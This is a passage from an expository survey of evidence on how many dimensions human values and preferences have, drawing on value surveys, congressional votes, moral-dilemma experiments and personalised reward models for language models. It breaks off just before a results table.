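Schmidt and colleagues found eight types in value data, but that number is also uncertain. They used the answers of 41,293 Europeans to 21 questions to compute scores on Schwartz's ten values, then fitted models with 3 to 20 types. Measures of fit did not single out eight. BIC fell from about 672,000 with three types to 524,000 with eight and 404,000 with twenty, and both BIC and AIC were still falling at twenty.

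Schmidt and colleagues chose eight types because adding a ninth brought no significant improvement on one statistical test, and because eight gave the best balance between similarity within types and differences between them. However, adding an eleventh, a twelfth and several later types did bring significant improvements on the same test, as one would expect if people vary continuously.

The general level of the ratings also affected the result. When the analysis used only three types, people in one type rated all the values highly and people in another rated them all low. When Schmidt and colleagues repeated the analysis with centred ratings, they found fewer than eight types, and they note that earlier studies usually settled on three to five. Types that differ only in level would not help a researcher predict comparisons.

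### Votes in Congress

In Jacoby's survey, respondents' rankings of five values accounted for 36% of the variance in where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative. The roll-call votes of the US Congress, which record how each member voted, are the longest-studied data on dimensions in binary choices. A legislator who votes on a bill is choosing between the bill and the status quo, so each vote is a pairwise comparison.

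Political scientists usually analyse these votes with an ideal-point model. As with the ideal library sizes, multiplying out the squares leaves a weighted sum, but here each vote also has a constant. Chen and Li used the same form for yes-or-no answers. Researchers don't need to know what the bills contain, because they can estimate the constants, the votes' scores and the legislators' positions together. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) developed a Bayesian method for this in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*.

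Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal fitted a related model to votes in Congress from 1789 to 1985. One dimension, which in modern times runs from left to right, classified about 83% of individual votes correctly, and adding a second raised this to about 85%. If a bill passes by 65 votes to 35, predicting that everyone votes with the majority is right 65% of the time without using any dimensions. Compared with that rule, the one-dimensional model makes about half as many errors, and the second dimension removes only a few more.

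In *Linear Probability Models of the Demand for Attributes*, Heckman and Snyder estimated more dimensions than Poole and Rosenthal had and concluded that members of Congress vote on more than ideology. They found that issue-specific attributes were also an important influence.

Both sides could be right, because they use different standards for what counts as a dimension. Suppose an attribute affects 2% of votes and improves accuracy on those votes by 15 points. It would raise overall accuracy by only 0.3 points, which would be hard to notice when comparing 83% with 85%. But a two-year Congress has more than a thousand votes, so a statistical test might easily detect the attribute's effect. Twenty such attributes, each affecting different votes, would together raise overall accuracy by 6 points.

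Some of Heckman and Snyder's dimensions may also have come from their method. They assumed that the probability of a yes vote is a weighted sum of the legislator's positions, without a curve to keep it between 0 and 1. If legislators lie on a single line and vote almost without error, their votes form steps like those in the table of residents who differ only in their concern for health, and factoring the votes directly gives extra dimensions.

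### Parties and agendas

Congressional votes could appear to have few dimensions even if legislators' values have many. Party leaders press members to vote together, so a member who privately dislikes a bill may support it anyway. Leaders also influence which bills reach a vote, and they have reason to hold back bills that would divide their own party. If a two-party town council voted only on projects that the parties disagreed about, its votes would fit on one line no matter how many things each councillor cared about. Clinton and colleagues designed their method so that researchers can add information about party pressure and agenda changes to the model.

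Surveys of politicians avoid both problems, because no party leader controls the answers and the researcher chooses the questions. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) compares a survey of US state legislators with a survey of ordinary citizens. On the questions both groups answered, a single dimension accounted for 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among citizens. Pressure on individual votes therefore can't fully explain why politicians' positions line up. Parties might still have produced the pattern earlier, by selecting candidates who agree with them or teaching members which positions go together.

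### Stable opinions that do not line up

Lauderdale and colleagues mainly studied citizens. They used a survey by David Broockman, who asked Americans about policies such as taxes, gun control, abortion and immigration in January 2014 and again in late February. The January survey had 1,137 respondents, 513 of whom answered again in February. The response options for each question ran from one extreme policy to the other, with the status quo in the middle.

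Asking the same questions twice made it possible to divide each answer into three parts:

answer of person i to question j at time t = βⱼθᵢ + νᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ

Here θᵢ is the person's position on a dimension that all the questions share, and βⱼ is how strongly question j depends on it. The product of the two is the ideological part. The term νᵢⱼ is the person's own view on the issue, which stays the same in both interviews but can't be predicted from their other answers. Lauderdale and colleagues call it idiosyncrasy. The last term, εᵢⱼₜ, is instability, which covers whatever changes from one interview to the next. The sum is on a continuous scale, and the model converts it into one of the response options.

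On average, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation, idiosyncrasy for 42% and instability for 45% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Some issues differed greatly from the average. Respondents had stable opinions on immigration and marijuana, but their positions on other issues barely helped predict them. Their opinions on unions were both unstable and hard to predict. Adding a second shared dimension raised ideology's share to 24% and reduced idiosyncrasy's, while instability stayed the same. Even then, more than half of the stable variation was specific to single issues.

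These shares imply a particular kind of learning curve. If a question divides people evenly and the quantities are normally distributed, a model that accounts for a share s of the variation predicts a fraction

1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

of the answers correctly. This gives about 62% for one shared dimension and 66% for two. A model that also knew each person's stable view on each issue would reach about 77%, which is the noise ceiling. Suppose a researcher learned a respondent's position on the two shared dimensions from a modest number of questions and then predicted their answers on new issues. Accuracy would level off at about 66%, eleven points below the ceiling, because answers about taxes and guns can't show what this person thinks about immigration. The curve would have an early elbow even though the respondent had a separate opinion on every issue.

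The shares also varied with political knowledge. Lauderdale and colleagues split the sample in half by score on a politics quiz. One dimension accounted for 23% of the variation in the more knowledgeable half and 12% in the less knowledgeable half, while instability accounted for 38% and 51%. The dimension itself also differed between the halves. Opinions on guns and unions were among the best predictors of other opinions in the less knowledgeable half and among the worst in the more knowledgeable half.

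Some of the instability may come from the survey itself. When Lauderdale and colleagues merged all the options on each side of the status quo, leaving three, the ideological share rose from 14% to 20% and the share due to instability fell by the same amount. People were more consistent about which way policy should move than about how far. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, argue more broadly that other researchers have overstated both the instability and the incoherence of public opinion. Lauderdale and colleagues interviewed each person only twice, so they couldn't separate random answers from real changes of mind, although they found very little sign that people had moved along the ideological dimension.

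### Weak structure and many dimensions

A low ideological share does not by itself show that there are many shared dimensions. Marble and Tyler (2021), in *The Structure of Political Choices*, point out that researchers have often confused dimensionality with a lack of constraint, which is how well one opinion predicts others. If residents' views on the clinic are only slightly related to their views on the library, constraint is low, but a single dimension may still capture the whole relationship. Marble and Tyler measured the two separately with cross-validation. They found that one dimension was enough for both American politicians and the public, and that politicians were more constrained.

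This seems to conflict with the second dimension in Lauderdale and colleagues' study, but the two studies measured different things. Lauderdale and colleagues estimated how much variation two dimensions account for. Marble and Tyler used cross-validation, which can miss a weak dimension when each person gives few answers.

Opinions specific to one issue pose a harder problem for any count of dimensions, because they don't help to predict anything else in the survey. In Lauderdale and colleagues' model, each issue in effect has its own dimension. Leaving these dimensions out would ignore opinions that influence what people do. In *Idiosyncratic issue opinion and political choice*, Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty (2025) used British surveys in which the same people were interviewed repeatedly. They found that these idiosyncratic opinions were widespread and had a significant effect on political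 choices, and they describe electoral politics as highly multidimensional.

Whether an opinion looks idiosyncratic also depends on the other questions in the survey. If only one question is about immigration, a person's stable view of it can't predict any other answer. If ten questions cover immigration issues such as refugees, work visas and border controls, the same view predicts the answers to all of them and counts as a shared dimension. Rovny and Marks (2016) argue that the choice of issues decides how many dimensions a researcher finds. They show that major public opinion surveys give widely divergent estimates because they include different issues, at different levels of abstraction.

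## Experiments on moral choices and individual elicitation

In an experiment, the researcher chooses which attributes differ between the options, which limits how many dimensions the answers can reveal. The largest experiment on moral choices is the Moral Machine, a website about a driverless car whose brakes have failed. Visitors decide whether the car should stay in its lane or swerve, and different people or animals die in each case. In one dilemma, staying kills three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's passengers, a child and two adults. Each session has 13 of these pairwise comparisons, and visitors from more than two hundred countries have made about forty million choices.

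### The designer's list

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists nine factors that vary between dilemmas: the characters' age, gender, social status, fitness and species, how many of them there are, whether they are crossing legally, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve. The dilemmas don't involve the visitor's family or any promises, so how much a visitor cares about these can't affect the answers. If visitors choose by a weighted sum of the nine factors, the table of their log-odds has a rank of at most nine, however many considerations affect their choices elsewhere in life.

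The limit also depends on how the researcher describes the dilemmas. The site uses twenty characters, including a girl, a female doctor, a pregnant woman and a dog. A model can give each character its own utility, which takes twenty numbers before it accounts for swerving or traffic signals. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used 18 features that characters can share, so that a female doctor counts as both female and a doctor. A visitor might also care about age only when the pedestrians are crossing illegally, and including such combinations of features raises the number much further. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, count more than 11,000 possible three-way combinations.

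### Eight answers from each person

Most visitors answer too few questions for a researcher to estimate 18 weights from their answers alone. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) uses 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. It combines models of these voters into one model that can decide for the group. The paper tests the accuracy of the combined model, so the results don't show how predictable individual voters are.

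Kim and colleagues predicted individual answers by using other people's answers to help estimate each person's weights. They assumed that people's weights vary around a group average and that some weights are correlated. For example, if people who give a high weight to infants also tend to give a high weight to pregnant women, the model can use an answer about an infant to estimate both weights. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the next five, using groups of 4 to 128 people.

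The full model kept improving as the group grew. A model that estimated each person's weights separately did not improve with more people, and a model that gave everyone the same weights improved but remained less accurate than the full model. Eight answers therefore contain some information about how a person differs from others, even when there are more weights than answers. But Kim and colleagues varied the number of people and kept the answers per person at eight, so their curves could not show the kind of elbow Zarncke expects.

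### What a weighted sum misses

Agrawal and colleagues studied how people choose on average. They took about 15 million answers to dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, and tested a series of models on answers withheld from fitting:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| A utility for each character | 71.9% |
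| Utilities and penalties together | 75.6% |
| The same, plus six contrasts such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| The same, plus further contrasts | 76.4% |
| The same, plus two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| The same, plus three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The model with utilities and penalties has only 22 parameters, yet it comes within 1.2 points of a neural network with more than 3,000.

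Agrawal and colleagues looked for what the simple model was missing in the dilemmas where its predictions differed most from the network's. Comparing it with the raw answers would have misled them, because the largest errors were often noise. For example, in one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% of people made that choice, and the network predicted 17%.

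The comparison with the network revealed a real error in the simple model's predictions for dilemmas that set a human against an animal. If the human was crossing illegally and the car had to swerve to avoid them, the model added two penalties, whose sum outweighed the difference in utility between a human and an animal. In one such dilemma, it predicted that 70% of people would let the human die, but only 30% did. People seemed to follow a rule that humans come first, whatever the other circumstances.

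Agrawal and colleagues found another departure from weighted sums in dilemmas about children. A visitor chooses between saving a girl and saving an old woman, then the experimenter adds the same adult to both sides. In a weighted sum the adult's utility cancels, so the choice should stay the same. It stayed the same when the girl was crossing legally, but when she was crossing illegally, adding the adult made people less willing to save her side. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who breaks the rules but not a group that includes an adult. They tested this in a new experiment with 12 comparisons, and found a difference in three of the four where they expected one and no difference in seven of the eight where they expected none.

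As in Congress, average accuracy hides such effects. The rule about humans and animals changed some predictions by 40 points, but all the added contrasts and combinations raised overall accuracy by only 1.2 points. A researcher looking only at overall accuracy could reasonably stop at the weighted sum, and would then mispredict what most people do when a jaywalker and a dog are both in danger.

The learning curves in this study also show why a flat curve is ambiguous. The simple models did well with small samples but barely improved as the sample grew. The neural network started out worse but kept improving and overtook them. The simple models' curves levelled off because those models could not capture the patterns that remained in the data. To rule this out for a resident's learning curve, a researcher would have to fit a more flexible model to the same answers and check that it levels off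 at the same height.

Agrawal and colleagues also give an upper bound of 80.4%, the accuracy of predicting the most common answer to each dilemma. This figure is inflated because it is calculated and scored on the same answers, so a dilemma that only one person answered would count as perfectly predictable. However, the bound applies only to models that predict the same answer for everyone. A model that used each person's priorities could exceed it, so it is not the noise ceiling for an individual.

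### The same question on different days

People rarely see the same question twice in the Moral Machine, so its data can't show how consistent they are. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of the paper's two studies described each patient by five attributes: the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and attributes shuffled to make the repetition less obvious. The results cover 52 people who each gave at least 300 answers.

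For each repeated pair, Boerstler and colleagues calculated how often a person gave their own more common answer. If the changes are unpredictable, the average of these shares is the noise ceiling. It can be compared with the accuracy of predicting the group's more common answer for everyone:

| Pair of patients | Predicting the group's usual answer | Predicting each person's usual answer |
|---|---|---|
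| First controversial pair | 63% | 86% |
| Second controversial pair | 53% | 86% |
| Third controversial pair | 72% | 88% |
| Three uncontroversial pairs | over 99% | about 99% |

On the controversial pairs, the ceiling averages about 87%. The group split almost evenly on the second pair, but most individuals had a clear preference. A model that ignored who was answering would therefore do hardly better than chance on that pair. These ceilings are slightly too high, because even random answers usually favour one option. Someone who tossed a coin for all twenty repetitions would give their more common answer 59% of the time on average.

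A researcher who asks each question only twice can't read the ceiling directly from the number of reversals. If a person gives their usual answer with probability p, and the two answers are independent, they differ with probability

2p(1 − p).

On average, participants reversed their answers on about 19% of the controversial pairs. The lowest ceiling consistent with that rate is 81% (100% minus 19%), which would be correct if some people were perfectly consistent and the rest guessed. If everyone were equally consistent, the ceiling would be 89%. The actual ceiling is 87%, and finding it required more than two answers per question.

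The ceiling for an ordinary set of questions depends on how many are close calls. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model with weighted attributes to each person's answers. On the controversial pairs, people were less consistent when the model gave the two patients similar utilities, and they took longer when they departed from their usual answer. Kim and colleagues similarly found that Moral Machine visitors took longer over dilemmas their model rated close to even. Both findings support the assumption that noise is greatest when people are nearly indifferent.

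Across all six repeated pairs, easy and hard, the average ceiling was 93%. A flexible model fitted to each person matched 89% of their answers on average. If the other questions were about as hard as the repeated ones, the model was roughly four points below the ceiling, or further below if the 89% includes answers used to fit it. Five attributes were therefore nearly enough to account for these choices, which is unsurprising because the participants knew nothing else about the patients.

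### Changing weights

Some of the inconsistency may come from changes in how people weigh the attributes. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs. Models of two different people, each fitted to all of that person's sessions, agreed on 73%. The models fitted to all sessions contained less estimation error than the single-session models, so the small gap between the two figures understates how much more people differ from one another than from themselves across sessions.

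A control condition shows how much disagreement comes from having only one session's answers. Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who applied a fixed rule without error, and models fitted to different sessions agreed on 89% of pairs. If the errors of two such models are independent, each is wrong about 6% of the time. The k/N law gives an error rate of about 4% for the best possible predictor with five features and 60 random questions, so theory and simulation are fairly close. The drop from 89% to 80% for real participants reflects slips, changes of mind, or both.

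The fixed rules were lexical. In the smaller study, which used four attributes, the kidney went to the patient with more child dependents. If the patients were tied, it went to the one who drank less, then to the one with fewer past crimes, and finally to the one who would gain more life. Because each attribute had only three levels, adding up the attributes with weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 gives exactly the same choices. The largest possible advantage on the last three attributes adds up to 26, which is less than the 27 from a one-level advantage on the first. Therefore, no set of answers in this experiment could have shown whether a person added the attributes or worked down a list.

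Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with eight attributes and 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, so the ceilings were between 80% and 94%. Consistency varied greatly between people. They trained a small neural network on each person's answers, and its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. If a learning curve levels off at 75%, the model could therefore have reached the ceiling for one person but still be missing much of what another cares about.

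Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse as the number of questions since training grew. A researcher who collected hundreds of answers over several weeks would be averaging over shifting weights. The curve could flatten because the old answers no longer described the person.

Keswani and colleagues used the entropy of the fitted importances to measure how many attributes each person used. The exponential of this entropy gives an effective number of attributes, by the same formula as Roy and Vetterli's effective rank. Among people with relatively stable answers, the entropy tended to fall from one session to the next, as their most important attribute gained influence. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been tired or settling on what mattered to them. Either way, the number of dimensions a researcher finds could depend on which session the answers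 come from.

People who seemed to use more attributes were also less consistent. This may be because weighing many considerations makes choices harder, but the method could also produce this result by itself. If a person answered at random, a model fitted to 60 answers would usually give each of the eight attributes some small, meaningless importance. The entropy would then be high even though the person used no attributes.

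### Accuracy against the number of questions

Sengupta, Srebro and Evans (2019), in *Simple Surveys*, measured how prediction accuracy grows with the number of questions each person answers. People judged three sets of 100 items: street scenes for safety, works of art for how much they liked them, and short animal clips for how funny they were. Different groups of about fifty people answered 80 questions in one of four formats, including pairwise comparisons and ratings on a slider. A matrix factorisation model, which learns item scores and each person's weights together, then predicted 20 further comparisons by each person.

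Slider ratings of the animal clips gave the most accurate predictions, with an error of 32% after 8 questions, about 25% after 16 and 15% after 80. Pairwise comparisons were less informative than the slider and about as informative as ratings on a five-point scale, even though one comparison provides at most one bit of information.

Three points are too few to locate a noise ceiling, because they are nearly compatible with two quite different ceilings. If a curve is drawn through the first and last values, accuracy would eventually reach 87% if excess error falls as 1/N, or 93% if it falls as 1/√N. At 16 questions, the two curves imply errors of 23% and 25%, respectively. The observed value fits the second curve better, but each error rate is based on only about a thousand test comparisons and is therefore uncertain by more than a percentage point.

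Part of the improvement also came from overlap between the items people rated and the items in the test. After 80 ratings, there was a 64% chance that a person had already rated both items in a test comparison, compared with less than 1% after 8 ratings. The later part of the curve therefore reflects learning about both a person's general preferences and their opinions of particular clips. A researcher interested in latent dimensions would have to test on items the person had never seen.

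Accuracy rose quickly and then tapered off for the street scenes and the animal clips, but it rose in a straight line for the artworks. Sengupta and colleagues suggest that people were discovering their taste in art during the experiment, and some participants wrote to thank the researchers for the experience. If so, the accuracy curve for the artworks lacks an elbow because preferences were changing, and its shape is not evidence about the number of dimensions.

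For slider ratings, the two largest dimensions accounted for 41% of the variation for street scenes, 42% for animal clips and 47% for artworks. In a full table of random noise of the same size, they would account for only about 11%, so the ratings have real structure. Sengupta and colleagues interpreted the dimensions by looking at the pictures. Among the street scenes, the first ran from tidy to chaotic and the second from greenery to pavement. But they chose two dimensions to draw maps, and did not test whether two were enough. The remaining variation, more than half of the total, could be noise, further dimensions or opinions about single items.

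These are judgements of taste and perception, so they are only indirect evidence about values. Someone who laughs at a dog on a treadmill gives up nothing, whereas a resident choosing between a clinic and a library may have to give up something they care about. The method would also work for public projects or moral dilemmas, but the number of dimensions could be different.

Fatigue can flatten any of these curves. Sengupta and colleagues found that people answered faster as the survey went on, which could reflect either practice or less care. If a tired resident answers 30% of questions at random, each answer to a close call carries only about half as much information about their weights as before. Marketing researchers often keep surveys short with adaptive questionnaires, which choose each question based on earlier answers. Noisy answers to close calls limit how many questions this saves,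 and people in the kidney studies were indeed least consistent on close calls.

### Asking for the utility function itself

A researcher could also ask people to compare values directly instead of inferring them from choices between projects. *240 questions for your utility function*, a LessWrong post that presents no data, proposes doing this with sixteen intrinsic values taken from Frankena's list, with truth merged into knowledge and beauty into aesthetic experience. For each of the 120 pairs, the player states how many times more they value one than the other. Someone playing alone answers each pair twice, once in a story where they gain the first value at the expense of the second and once in a story with the reverse trade.

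Most of the 120 ratios would be redundant if people were consistent. A consistent resident who values health twice as much as freedom and freedom three times as much as beauty would value health six times as much as beauty. Fifteen ratios, such as those between health and each other value, would determine the remaining 105, which can therefore be used to test consistency. The extra ratios also reduce error. If the logarithms of the stated ratios have independent errors of equal size, using all 120 pairs makes the estimated ratio between freedom and beauty four times as precise as calculating it from their separate comparisons with health.

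The stories, however, do not always measure ratios of value. In one, a dissident is in hospital under the care of doctors who support the regime, and each day of speaking freely adds a day to the recovery. The player decides how to divide the days of each week between speech and health. If each additional day spent on either were worth the same as the one before, anyone who valued health even slightly more would spend all seven days on it. People split the week because the first day of free speech is worth more to them than the seventh. The ratio of days equals the ratio of the weights on speech and health only if the value of each grows with the logarithm of the time spent on it.

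Even perfectly consistent ratios would not show that a person has sixteen values, because the designer chose that number. A complete utility function would also need to score every possible outcome on every value. The resident might decide how much beauty matters relative to health and still have no rule for how much beauty a fountain adds to a square. Arbital's argument about description length concerns these scoring rules.

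When people do state ratios, the ratios are often inconsistent by large factors. Six researchers in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, each spent one to two hours comparing the value of 15 research documents. An app chose the pairs using a sorting method that ruled out cycles, so each researcher's answers produced a ranking, but the ratios could still conflict. One researcher said directly that one document was 33 times as valuable as another, but the same person's comparisons through two intermediate documents implied 400 times. For another researcher, one set of comparisons linking two documents implied a ratio of 10, and a different set linking the same two implied 50,000.

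The researchers ranked the documents fairly similarly, but the distance from the least to the most valuable document ranged from about 5 orders of magnitude for one researcher to more than 12 for another. Some of this disagreement may be about facts, because the value of a research document depends on what it led other people to do. Two researchers with the same values could give very different ratios if they disagreed about who had read a document.

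## Preference data collected to train language models

Developers of language models collect comparisons from thousands of people at a time. Each person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developers fit a reward model to these answers, then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores. The usual reward model pools everyone's answers and gives each response a single utility. If half the users like short responses and half like long ones, that utility can only be a compromise between them. Newer reward models take into account who gave each answer, and researchers can vary the number of dimensions in them.

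### Reward functions that users share

These models give user i's utility for response y to prompt x as

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁ φ₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂ φ₂(x, y) + … + wᵢₖ φₖ(x, y).

All users share the reward functions φ₁ to φₖ, and each user has their own k weights. A user's reward for a response is the weighted sum of these functions, as in the town example, except that nobody scores the responses by hand. Almost every response is new, so the functions have to work on responses that nobody has compared before. A language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, and each function computes its score from that list. The computer learns the functions and the weights together from the comparisons. For a new user, it can keep the functions fixed and estimate only the k weights.

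The formula has no separate term for what the users agree on, so a model with six functions may describe only five ways they differ.

Two public datasets record who gave each answer. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models, often about contested values. Community Alignment, by Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues, has 15,000 participants from five countries and far more answers per person. In both datasets, answers reflect both values and style. The recorded answer is the same whether someone prefers a response about euthanasia because they share its view or because it is shorter.

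### Six functions for simulated users

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, estimated how many functions are worth including. Their model, PReF, needs many users to judge the same pairs of responses, but PRISM's participants did not share prompts. So they gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o the profiles of about 1,500 PRISM participants and asked it which response each participant would prefer. Each profile includes the person's age, religion, education, a statement of their values, and ratings of how much they care about qualities such as creativity and factuality. They simulated 50 users' choices for each of 2,262 pairs, which produced about 110,000 comparisons, or 3% of all possible combinations of user and pair.

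For each new simulated user, PReF estimated the weights from 40 answers and predicted the user's other answers. Predictions improved as the number of functions, k, increased, but the gains were small beyond six. A scree plot of the table of answers had an elbow at about the same number. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest using the scree plot to choose k without fitting a model for every value.

The two plots agree, which is encouraging, but neither establishes that there are six dimensions. With 40 answers, each additional weight adds about 1/80 to the log-loss by the k/(2N) rule, although PReF's penalty on large weights reduces this somewhat. A real but weak function can therefore fail to improve predictions. In the earlier example of an endless series of shrinking dimensions, the best number to use with 40 answers would be five. The scree plot doesn't depend on how many answers a new user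 gives, but it comes from a sparse table of yes-or-no answers, which can create spurious dimensions. Shenfeld and colleagues also located its elbow by eye instead of comparing it with scrambled tables.

A more basic limitation is that GPT-4o simulated the users' answers. The six dimensions may be the ways in which its simulated users vary with their profiles. Real people are less consistent than simulated users and have preferences that their profiles don't mention. For each pair, another language model had also revised an original response to suit a randomly chosen profile, so the two responses tended to differ in ways that the profiles describe.

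### How quickly simulated users become predictable

Shenfeld and colleagues also built a dataset of simulated users whose preferences they knew. They chose seven attributes, each with two opposite traits, such as verbose or concise, formal or informal, and humorous or serious. Each user preferred two traits from different attributes, which gives 84 possible users, and GPT-4o played each of them on the same 100 pairs of responses. After training, the researchers asked GPT-4 to label each main dimension based on the responses at either end. Some of the labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched the built-in attributes.

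They compared PReF on these users with two earlier methods. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) condenses a user's answers into a hidden code, and Pluralistic Alignment (PAL) is an ideal-point model:

| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

It is unclear what these percentages measure. In the text, Shenfeld and colleagues describe them as areas under the ROC curve, a measure of prediction on which random guessing scores 50%. In the table caption, they call them win rates, which would be how often a judge preferred a tailored response to an untailored one.

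PReF gained six points when the number of answers rose from 5 to 10, and only two more when it rose from 10 to 20. A smooth curve explains these gains as well as an elbow at about ten answers does. If the shortfall from a ceiling is proportional to 1/N, the values at 5 and 10 answers imply a ceiling of 89% and predict 86% at 20 answers, which is within the margin of error of the observed 85%. VPL did not improve between 10 and 20 answers, so a researcher who had tried only VPL might have concluded that there was nothing more to learn about these users, even though PReF was still improving.

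The position of the curve depends heavily on what the researcher already knows. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each user's answers alone, it needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance, about 25 times as many as PReF needed for users with the same preferences. Zarncke's elbow at 150 comparisons could therefore come far too late if the researcher has already learned the functions from other people, and far too early otherwise.

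Choosing the questions also reduces the number needed. After each answer, PReF finds the combination of weights whose estimate is most uncertain, then generates two responses that differ along that combination. Fifteen of these questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. This reduction, by a factor of about 2.7, is much smaller than the exponential reduction possible when answers contain no noise.

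### A test with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. (A breakdown of the results in the appendix refers to 25.) Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF selected the first 15 comparisons to estimate the volunteer's weights, using the functions it had learned from the 84 simulated users. The other 15 compared GPT-4o's default response with a version revised to suit the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the revised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some chose it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

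The result shows that functions learned from simulated users can help tailor responses to real people. It does not show how much the volunteers differed from one another, because they never saw responses tailored to somebody else. If most scientists at these universities wanted more concise answers than GPT-4o gives, making every answer more concise could also have won about two thirds of the comparisons. A researcher could test this by showing each volunteer a response tailored to another randomly chosen volunteer.

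### A formatting fault in LoRe

Evidence from real users initially looked much stronger. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, used the same weighted sum of shared functions, computed from the embeddings of an existing reward model. They split 1,286 PRISM participants into two equal groups and learned the functions from the first. For the second group they estimated only the weights, from an average of 3.87 comparisons per person:

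| Method | People used to learn the functions | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| One function for everyone, fitted to PRISM | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

A gain of ten points from fewer than four answers would suggest that people differ in very few ways, because four answers can hardly determine more than four weights.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault in the code that Bose and colleagues released. The code stored the preferred response as plain text but the rejected one as a list, so the rejected response reached the model with extra brackets, quotation marks and commas. A model could pick out the preferred response from the punctuation. The test data had the same fault, so testing on unseen comparisons did not reveal it.

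After Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, accuracy on unseen comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model. They report linking the fault to the published results through private correspondence with Bose and colleagues. The published figure for PRISM was 71%, not 98%, so the fault evidently didn't affect every run to the same extent. The code also mistakenly used numbers from an internal layer of the network as the existing reward model's scoring function, so the baseline was wrong too.

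The formatting fault would also have misled anyone trying to count the dimensions of human preferences. With the extra punctuation, all of LoRe's functions converged on the one direction in the embedding that separates clean text from text with brackets, so a researcher would have found a single dimension that predicted nearly every choice.

### Weights that can be negative

LoRe requires each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to one, which changes the meaning of k. With one function, everyone has a weight of 1 and therefore the same preferences. If one user likes jokes and another dislikes them, LoRe needs two functions, one that rewards jokes and one that penalises them. One function would be enough if weights could be negative.

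Eldagla and colleagues tested LoRe and their own method on artificial users whose preferences they had constructed. LoRe, which allows only non-negative weights, predicted 50.9% of unseen choices with one function and 88.8% with two. Their method, which also allows negative weights, predicted 89.0% with one. Non-negative weights on a function and its opposite produce the same preferences as a positive or negative weight on the function alone.

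The two ways of counting differ by at most one, because k + 1 functions with non-negative weights can replace k functions with signed ones. In a plane, for example, three directions at 120 degrees to one another are enough to reach every point with non-negative weights. The difference matters most when k is small. Two dimensions under LoRe's rule might represent a single way in which users disagree.

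### Separating shared and individual preferences

Eldagla and colleagues' method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each user's weights into two parts:

wᵢ = w̄ + δᵢ.

The first part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and δᵢ is user i's departure from it. Separate penalties keep each part from growing too large. After fitting, the researcher can set every δᵢ to zero and see how much accuracy falls, which measures how much the model's accuracy depends on differences between users. Overall accuracy doesn't measure this, because a personalised model may beat an older reward model only by learning what the whole group likes.

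They first applied the method to 200 English-speaking users of Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. They used 60% of the conversation turns for fitting, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing, and repeated the fit with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 functions. The existing reward model correctly predicted 64.0% of the test comparisons. Reward Basis Decomposition reached about 67%, while the corrected LoRe fell to about 61%. LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons, so it had mostly memorised them.

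The individual parts contributed nothing measurable: removing them changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. Eldagla and colleagues checked whether their penalty on the individual parts had suppressed real differences, but the result was the same without it. It was also the same for the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons each.

Accuracy hardly depended on the number of functions, k, so a researcher choosing k by predictive accuracy would have chosen k = 1. With one function, though, an individual part can only strengthen, weaken or reverse the shared preference. Only a reversal changes which response the model predicts, and reversals occurred in 13 of 1,000 fits. The results with five or more functions are therefore the informative ones.

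The method also failed to find individual differences in new users. Eldagla and colleagues learned the functions and the shared weights from 140 users, then estimated only the individual parts for 60 others:

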